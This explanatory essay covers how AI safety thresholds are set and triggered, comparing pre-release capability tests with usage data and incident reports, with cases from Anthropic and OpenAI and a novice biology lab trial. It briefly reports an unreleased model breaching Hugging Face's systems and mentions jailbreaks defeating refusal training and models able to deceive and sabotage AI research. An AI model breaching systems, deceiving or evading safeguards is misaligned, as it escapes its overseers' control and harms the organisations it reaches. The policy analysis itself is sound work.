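# Usage metrics and incident reports as triggers for AI safety thresholds

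## What a safety threshold is and what evidence can trigger it

In AI governance, a safety threshold is a line that a developer or regulator sets in advance. The developer must add protections for any model that crosses it. Most thresholds in use today are capability thresholds, for which the developer describes a level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner to a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt for any model that reaches it. Safeguards are measures that keep an ability from causing harm, including refusals, monitoring, limits on access, and security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere.

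Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more have since joined them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the twelve policies that were public by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA each had one.

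Someone also has to establish that a model has crossed the threshold. The trigger is the observation that counts as a crossing and so sets off the promised response. Developers have mostly looked for it by testing models before release. Once a model is in use, logs of users' requests and the model's responses provide further evidence, as do incident reports. Whether this evidence could serve as a trigger depends on which part of a threshold it is meant to replace.

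### The four parts of a threshold

A threshold policy has four parts: a harm that people fear, an observable indicator, a value of the indicator that counts as crossing the threshold, and a response. In a flood warning, the harm is water in people's houses, the indicator is the height of the river at a gauge, the value is a mark on the gauge, and the response is an order to leave.

One harm that the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, addresses is that someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, makes or obtains a chemical or biological weapon and uses it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Waiting to observe this harm would be too late to prevent it, so Anthropic uses an earlier indicator, the help that a model could give such a person. This help is usually called uplift,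 meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available. METR describes how Anthropic assessed uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic ran trials of how useful novices found the model, tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

The companies define the threshold's value only loosely. Anthropic sets it at the point where a model can "significantly help" such a person, and concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide the matter. OpenAI's equivalent, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is uplift that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI and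 Google DeepMind specify a baseline, but none of the three companies gives a number for how much help is enough. In practice, then, people at each company look at the test results and judge whether the help is significant. Under this wording, they could also consider evidence other than test results.

When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic applies what it calls its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls that exempt trusted users from those classifiers, paid and unpaid attempts to break the safeguards, threat intelligence, and security controls. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections.

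Each part can change while the others stay the same. The response has changed most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The value can also change. Version 3.0 set the threshold for novel weapons at significant help to teams with expert backing in developing weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised that threshold in May 2026, saying it did so to track the threat more closely. A model now meets the threshold if it can substitute for a scarce specialist, of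 whom there may be a few hundred in the world, and the threshold covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In principle, an unchanged model could have been on different sides of the threshold in April and June.

### Compute, capability, risk and outcome thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. Compute is easy to measure, and developers know the figure early. But it is a crude guide to danger, because better algorithms let developers build risky systems with less compute.

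A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In United States aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Outcome thresholds are newer, and Meta's framework is the usual example. The developer lists intolerable outcomes and scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them. Assessors then test whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The name is a little misleading, because the evidence still comes from tests rather than from outcomes that have occurred.

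Capability thresholds remain the most common type in company frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, ranked them first in February 2025, and METR found them in nine of the twelve policies ten months later. The Frontier Model Forum presents them as a compromise, more closely tied to danger than compute and easier to measure than risk. It also grants that a developer who relies on them alone may miss how people use a system after release. Usage data and incident records might fill that gap.

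*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the fullest discussion of whether to set the limit directly on harm. Its template for such a limit is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The paper gives several arguments for this approach. The limit concerns what society cares about. It can use the same unit, deaths or dollars, for biology and hacking, whereas capability thresholds that a company sets separately for each domain may allow far more risk in one than in another without anyone noticing. And a company that sets the limit in advance cannot wait to see the risk estimate before deciding what is acceptable.

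Their main objection is that nobody can produce the estimates reliably. Past incidents supply little data and the worst harms are rare by nature, so the numbers have to come from models and expert opinion. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers and weak points. A company that must keep its estimate under a limit also has a strong incentive to produce a low one.

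A toy calculation with invented figures illustrates the problem. Suppose n groups attempt a biological attack each year, and each succeeds with probability p₁ with a model's help and p₀ without it. The model then adds n × (p₁ − p₀) expected successful attacks a year. If society accepts one additional successful attack per thousand years, and ten groups try each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. No trial with a few dozen volunteers could detect a difference that small, and the value of n is also guesswork.

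Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold. Analysts would then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm, and use it to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on it. They also complain that companies tend to ask whether a capability could possibly lead to disaster, but not how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict, because other things may prevent the harm, such as attackers having no access to the model.

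Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on small-scale harm and on near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Such data would improve risk estimates and help show where to set capability thresholds. If the estimates became reliable, risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part. Koessler and colleagues' case against relying on risk thresholds therefore rests on a shortage of data, which could be temporary. Participants at a workshop of governments, developers and safety engineers debated the same issue, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Some held that AI is too new, with too few recorded incidents, for thresholds like aviation's. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

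### Evaluations, usage metrics and incidents

Three kinds of evidence could tell a developer that a model has crossed a line.

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can or will do, run by the developer or an outside body. It usually comes before release, though many policies also schedule tests during training and after deployment. A usage metric is measured once people are using the model, such as the number of harmful requests it fulfils per million conversations. An incident is an event in which an AI system has already contributed to harm or to a serious breach of its limits, though each law defines the term differently.

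In the biological case, an evaluation might find that volunteers get further through a laboratory protocol with the model than without it. A usage metric might be the share of accounts that asked for help growing a dangerous pathogen and received it. An incident might be a police raid that finds a culture and a chat log. In the toy calculation, the evaluation is evidence about p₁ − p₀, the usage metric gives a rough indication of n, and the incident is one sample of the result. Each covers something the others miss. They also differ in lead time, the interval between the trigger and the severe harm it is meant to prevent. A test before release can leave months, while an incident may leave no time at all if the first one is the catastrophe.

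Serious incidents can occur before a model is released, as one did in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments of another unreleased model, Astra, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its policy. This was enough for OpenAI to act, even though it was well short of proof that Astra had those capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the breach and the evaluation evidence as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed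 the Critical designation.

The policy treated the breach and the test results differently. The last published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, defines both its High and Critical levels by capabilities. A model crosses a threshold when an evaluation finds such a capability, while a breach can only suggest that the model has one. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so that may change.

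### Two meanings of "substitute"

People who propose using deployment data in place of tests can mean either of two things.

One option is substitute evidence. The capability threshold stays at significant help to a novice, but the developer relies on usage logs and incident reports instead of trials to judge whether the model can give that help. The other option is a substitute threshold, which limits harm instead of capability. The harm can be estimated, as in the scheme of Koessler and colleagues, or measured as a rate. A tolerance is a pre-set limit on a measured harm rate or on its change from a baseline.

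A model can cross a capability threshold while staying within a limit on harm, or the reverse. A model that could walk a novice through making a weapon has crossed the capability threshold, even if its refusals have held so far. Clean logs are poor evidence that it hasn't, because they reflect the refusals as much as the ability, but the same logs would indicate that it is within a limit on harm. Conversely, a mediocre model that a million swindlers use to write letters crosses no capability threshold but may exceed a limit on fraud. An argument that works for one kind of substitution can therefore fail for the other.

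Some current policies mix the two. Since version 3.0, the table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy has been headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one row makes usage part of the threshold itself. It covers AI systems that could sabotage the work of an AI company or, later, a government. To meet it, a system must be "highly relied on", have access to a great deal of sensitive material, and have a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and to deceive. Testing a model in isolation could not establish how much people rely on it, and Anthropic gives no figure for how much reliance counts as high. Another threshold, on automated AI research, can be met by an observed speed-up in AI progress.

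Experts tend to favour this sort of mixture. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) polled 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Respondents generally agreed that different thresholds should use different metrics, including deployment context, and that not every threshold needs to concern the model. The survey was not designed to test whether thresholds are a good idea, and its organisers warn that the questions may have suggested that they are.

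The law is less open to thresholds that aren't based on capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also draws on the company frameworks, according to GovAI. In Europe, developers who sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates or "other suitable metrics". The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory could therefore add a harm rate to its tiers but could not define them by a harm rate alone. The Californian statute, as METR reproduces it, also ties thresholds to capabilities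 but leaves developers to describe how they assess them. Both texts leave room for usage metrics and incident reports as evidence that a model has reached a capability threshold, but replacing that threshold with one based only on such data would need new rules in Europe and probably in California.

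## The case for relying on tests before release

Supporters of testing want a developer to learn what a model can do before anyone outside the company can misuse it. OpenAI wrote in its first framework, published in December 2023, that safety requires "proactive, science-based determinations" of when to go ahead with a model. Holden Karnofsky has given a fuller defence. He worked with METR on early proposals for such frameworks in 2023, and wrote two papers about them in 2024 as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Both papers disclose that he is married to the president of Anthropic and through her has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

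### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a developer's promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or further development if they aren't ready. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire, another name for a capability threshold.

In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to give a malicious person advice that creates a substantial chance of them making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests a chance above 10%, for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. This is more definite than the companies' wording. A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain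 the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Much of the argument rests on how long safeguards take to build. When Karnofsky was writing, users could get models to break almost any rule with jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that defeat a model's training to refuse. Nobody knew how to prevent this reliably without making models refuse harmless requests too. Anyone who held a model's weights could also remove the refusal training. A developer that waits until it needs solutions to these problems before working on them will start too late. An if-then commitment lets it plan hiring and spending around the date when it expects the capability.

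Karnofsky also thinks people who disagree about AI could agree on such a promise. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon would expect the promise to bring safeguards soon, and those who expect them late or never would expect it to require little more than the tests.

### Choosing the capabilities

Most abilities don't justify this much preparation. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria for the ones that do:

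- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause harm.
- The safeguards may be difficult. If they are quick and cheap, a developer can add them as soon as the risk looks possible.
- The potential damage is very high.
- The description of the capability is definite enough to guide the design of tests.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

For damage, he looks for a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, but he doesn't put a number on either likelihood. He bases the figures on the principle that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting the benefits people lose when a company delays or restricts a model. For comparison, he cites damage estimates of $10 billion for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and trillions for COVID-19. Biological weapons easily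 meet this standard. He is less sure of his two cyber tripwires and says that further analysis might not support them.

The damage must also stay high after society reacts. Karnofsky's example is fraud. If criminals began using a model for large-scale fraud, the first cases might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps with the same sort of AI, before losses became too great. In the earlier paper, he similarly concedes that the best way to handle risks that build up over many smaller incidents may be to notice them and react. His case for testing in advance is therefore much stronger for sudden catastrophes than for harms that accumulate.

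### Limit evals

The ideal test for the biological tripwire would be to tell amateurs to make and release a weapon, give only some of them the model, and compare the two groups' success. No one can run that experiment, so researchers have to approximate it. They can give volunteers similarly difficult laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat service to find out which steps novices need the most help with, then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The easiest option is to ask the model questions about biology.

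Most tests in 2024 were easy to run and could only rule out dangerous abilities. A model that does badly on questions about chemistry and biology is unlikely to be able to coach someone through making a weapon. A model that does well may or may not be able to, because the real task is much harder than answering questions. As models improve and score well on these tests, the results provide neither reassurance nor clear evidence of danger.

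Karnofsky proposes the limit eval, the hardest test of a capability that a developer could in principle run within a year or so and use for important decisions. For biology, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. For hacking, people as skilled as those in a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attempt very difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to take part.

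A model that passes a limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, since success in a controlled setting doesn't guarantee success outside it. But the developer would have no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky says the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. Limit evals also help developers design cheaper tests. If a task is a prerequisite for passing the limit eval, failing that task is evidence that the model is below the threshold.

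These tests take time, and companies release models often. In 2025, OpenAI gave this as a reason for relying on automated tests and using slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, to check them. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership has the final say on the group's recommendations.

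OpenAI runs the tests with the best available tools on a version of the model that almost never refuses. This avoids the problem with usage logs, which may look clean only because the model refused requests.

### Why not wait for harm?

A company could write its rule for biological weapons in either of two ways. Under a harm-based rule, it would add strong safeguards once someone has used a model to carry out an attack. Under a test-based rule, it would add them once tests indicate that a model could give a novice a 10% chance of success.

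If ten groups a year try to carry out an attack, as in the toy calculation above, and a model gives each a 10% chance of success, we should expect one successful attack a year. That is a thousand times the rate the calculation allowed. Under the harm-based rule, the company starts building safeguards only after the first attack. If they take a year to build, it should expect about one more attack before they are ready. If someone copies the weights in the meantime, the safeguards won't apply to that copy. Under the test-based rule, the company puts the safeguards in place before release, but it may spend money and restrict legitimate biologists because of a danger that would never have materialised.

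A defender of the harm-based rule could set the trigger lower, at a failed attack or a plot that police discover in time. This would answer much of the objection if such events usually came before a successful attack and the company heard about them. The argument for tests is strongest where a catastrophe is likely to happen before there is any clear sign of danger.

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes something close to this condition. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. And it must be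 "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that once the outcome occurs, people either feel its severe harms immediately or cannot avoid them because no feasible remedy exists.

The last two criteria limit how useful incident records can be. If a harm is net new, no one can have recorded a case of it before frontier AI made it possible. If it is also instantaneous or irremediable, learning from the first case means accepting severe harm. OpenAI says in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new ones may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". On this view, the absence of incidents is no reason to delay safeguards. Incident data can still be useful, since even a new kind of catastrophe may have smaller precursors. But a company that waited for the catastrophe itself before acting would defeat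 the purpose of the policy.

### Persuasion and other slow harms

In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. For this risk, OpenAI moved from thresholds and tests towards observation and rules of use.

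In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the only technical explanation he could find for excluding persuasion was the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. He traces this criterion to Meta, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its own criteria. He agrees that if society can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. But he worries that people might be unable to stop persuasion once it has begun, because they would have been persuaded not to.

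OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails. Its explanation also refers to its definition of severe harm, so OpenAI may have doubted that manipulation would kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A slow harm can still be irremediable, so persuasion would meet that part of the criterion if Mowshowitz is right about it. The exclusion therefore depends on a prediction that society will notice manipulation and be able to correct it.

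Karnofsky, who also favours tests, kept persuasion on his list. His tripwire is a dramatic fall in the cost of changing people's minds, such as the cost per vote changed. To test for it, a developer could ask an expert in political persuasion to design the best campaign they can with the model, then randomly assign volunteers to that campaign or to traditional methods and compare how many change their stated views or voting plans. So it may be possible to test for slow harms. Deciding how much persuasion is too much is difficult, and Karnofsky admits that the damage is hard to quantify.

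### When a test cannot settle the question

Tests can miss abilities that users later bring out with better prompts or tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of test results as a lower limit on what a model may do in real use. Karnofsky goes further and says it will probably never be possible to completely rule out a dangerous capability in a model. He recommends a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest the capability is near.

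Developers have put this caution into practice by treating a model as above the threshold when they cannot show that it is below. They do this because leaving a dangerous model unprotected could do far more damage than unnecessary safeguards would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unprotected model above the threshold has a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, which makes the expected damage $10 billion. If safeguards that would prevent all of it cost $500 million, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 5%. A developer following this reasoning would add the safeguards even if it thought the model was probably below the threshold.

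According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic provisionally declared in May 2025, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Crossing that threshold required ASL-3 protections, even though Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice build a weapon. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5 later in 2025. It treated the model as High for biology, though it said it did not have definitive evidence that the model met that threshold.

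The uncertainty can last a long time. In April 2026, almost a year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still applied the precaution to Claude Opus 4.7 and wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold. A provisional decision becomes permanent if better tests don't resolve the doubt.

Anthropic was less cautious about its upper threshold, for novel weapons. Anterola and colleagues quote its admission that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help if the threshold's wording at the time was taken "at face value". Anthropic argued that this literal reading did not match the risks its policy addressed, and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. It may have been right about the risks, but the rule for uncertain tests is no stricter than the threshold it applies to, and the company decides how to read that threshold.

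Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, while the assessment was still preliminary, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and limits on network access. Astra received the Critical designation in September. Had OpenAI waited until then to act, that work could have continued under weaker security.

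Such precautions require substantial compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The company also had too few written rules for the situation. In its 2025 framework, it had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework in August.

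### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced models with similar hacking abilities within about two weeks of each other. Only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. Anthropic had listed serious cyberattacks as a possible danger in an earlier version of its policy but said the threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0.

Anterola and colleagues compare GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on a test in which an AI agent must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. No model from before 2026 had finished it. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos in six, although an earlier report recorded three completions for Mythos. Both models completed 22 steps on average.

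Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos substantially exceeds GPT-5.5 on this measure, but ten attempts are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and about 26% to 88% for Mythos. The results do show that both models can sometimes carry out the whole attack.

In their account, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and responded with safeguards, trusted access for some users and a published report. Anthropic's Mythos also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy required no response. They take this as evidence that a written threshold leads a company to respond, and that without one nothing requires it to.

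The developers' documents support only part of this account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) confirms the company tested the model for advanced cyber and biological capabilities under its framework and released it with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" that sibling model as High in both areas, which is more guarded than saying the model has crossed the thresholds.

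The larger omission is Anthropic's decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes the decision to the large increase in capabilities. It instead gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. This restricted access more than OpenAI's response did, but Anthropic's policy did not require it. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the card's statement that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements.

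So Anthropic responded to what it knew of the model's abilities, but at its own discretion. As far as cyber risk was concerned, its policy would have allowed it to release Mythos to everyone in April. By June it had adopted different restrictions for different users of the next model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a general version that blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and a version without those blocks for a small number of trusted partners.

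Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum threshold that would have applied to both companies in April. A developer would have to add safeguards if a model's success rate on the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero, with the token budget, test set-up and number of attempts fixed in advance. They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run, but with their method any single success meets this requirement. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. A single success may be a reasonable trigger anyway, since it proves that the model can complete the attack. Ten failures are much weaker evidence that it cannot, and a larger token budget might change the result, because success on this test keeps rising with the budget.

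## The case for relying on observed use and harm

Completing an attack on a simulated network shows that a model can carry out the steps. How much damage it would do outside the simulation depends on who has access to it, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves. Tests mostly leave these things out, so some researchers want policy to give more weight to what people do with AI and what harm follows, though few of them want developers to stop testing.

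### What the advocates propose

The best-known proposal came out of the argument over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, written by seventeen researchers in September 2024 (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues), called for a blueprint matching conditions in society to policy responses. A condition could be a specific model capability or a specific demonstrated harm, so observed harm alone could trigger a response. People who disagree about how likely AI is to increase large cyberattacks could still agree on what to do if it did.

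They want research on the marginal risk of AI in each area before anyone draws up the blueprint. Marginal risk applies the idea of uplift to society as a whole. It is the risk that AI adds to what existing technology, such as search engines, already poses. They also want an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring after release, including reports of how people have misused AI and with what consequences.

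None of this would replace tests. The more contentious part of the proposal is that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. The proposal defines neither term. If a legal duty to test models counts as highly committal, the standard could prevent governments from collecting the evidence it requires. If only bans and licences count, Karnofsky could probably accept it. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that the blueprint closely resembles his if-then commitments. It also objected to others using the phrase "evidence-based" to delay regulation, since ideally there will never be evidence of an AI catastrophe.

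Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is stricter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes him as saying that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He considered the discussion of those risks still largely hypothetical. The paper sets his statement beside the proposal by Bommasani and colleagues, who want governments to start building the warning system now. Casado is concerned with when to make new law, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a broader view of evidence than Casado's wording suggests, counting modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms.

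Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor make the more fundamental argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology. They hold that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it. The text of a phishing email, for instance, is ordinary, and the malicious part is the attachment or linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are likewise general questions about synthetic biology. They conclude that the main defences should be placed where attacks arrive, as email scanners are.

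They limit this claim to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents or biased outputs. They also want models to refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They would keep red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but change its purpose. They see no point in asking whether someone can misuse a model, because someone always can. Instead, they want testers to find out what new abilities a model gives attackers, such as automating a cyberattack from scanning social media profiles to hiding the traces, so that defenders have time to prepare.

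*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and it objects to blanket statements that exclude either. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. If red teaming found that AI could automate a whole attack, Narayanan and Kapoor would want a response, which is roughly how a capability threshold works, although most of the response would fall to defenders instead of the developer. Their argument is strong against judging safety by a model's refusals, but it gives much less reason to doubt tests of capability.

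Estimating marginal risk doesn't require data from real use either, since a test can include a baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021. These estimates also go out of date. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an assessment that openly released models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. Two years later, GPT-5.5 and Mythos could complete the simulated network attack. Neither is openly released, but the earlier finding now needs checking.

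### The novice laboratory trial

The most detailed evidence of a gap between test scores and practical help comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the researchers tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

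The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff told them what to produce but not how, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

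Only four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

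The models' benchmark scores had given reason to expect a larger effect. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their performance on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Novices using models of the same generation also did very well on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The two studies measured different things, so the 4.16 and 1.4 figures are not directly comparable. But a developer that had seen only the computer-based results might have greatly overestimated how much its model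 would help in a laboratory.

Even a large effect in the laboratory might not translate fully into harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion rather than observation, but it suggests that they expected other obstacles to offset part of the effect.

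The trial is still an evaluation, since researchers planned it, turned off the classifiers and compared the result with a control group. Usage logs could not have provided that comparison, because no company can randomly assign members of the public to do without AI. The results are a good reason to distrust quick tests, and they support Karnofsky's call for harder and more realistic ones. Scale AI, where several of the computer study's researchers worked, concluded from that study that "model capability alone does not determine risk" and likewise recommended more interactive, task-based evaluation.

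The trial is also weak evidence that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that AI changed the completion rate by somewhere between a nine-percentage-point decrease and a six-point increase. That range is far too wide to check the limit of 0.01 percentage points in the earlier toy calculation.

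Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gave its staff "some confidence there was not a large effect", and that they saw signs of smaller ones. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the cloning.

Why AI helped so little is still in dispute. One explanation is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument about bioweapons in 2024. They wrote that the information was readily available and that the hard parts included culturing cells without killing them, though they allowed that AI might help with this. In the trial, AI seemed to help most with cell culture, while many participants had trouble getting correct answers about cloning, which depends heavily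 on analysing DNA sequences.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong with the cloning. Their analysis is a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank of 17. According to the original scoring, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, yet only 12 produced the right DNA, which suggested a failure of hands-on skill. But many had requested several fragments, and the notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41%.

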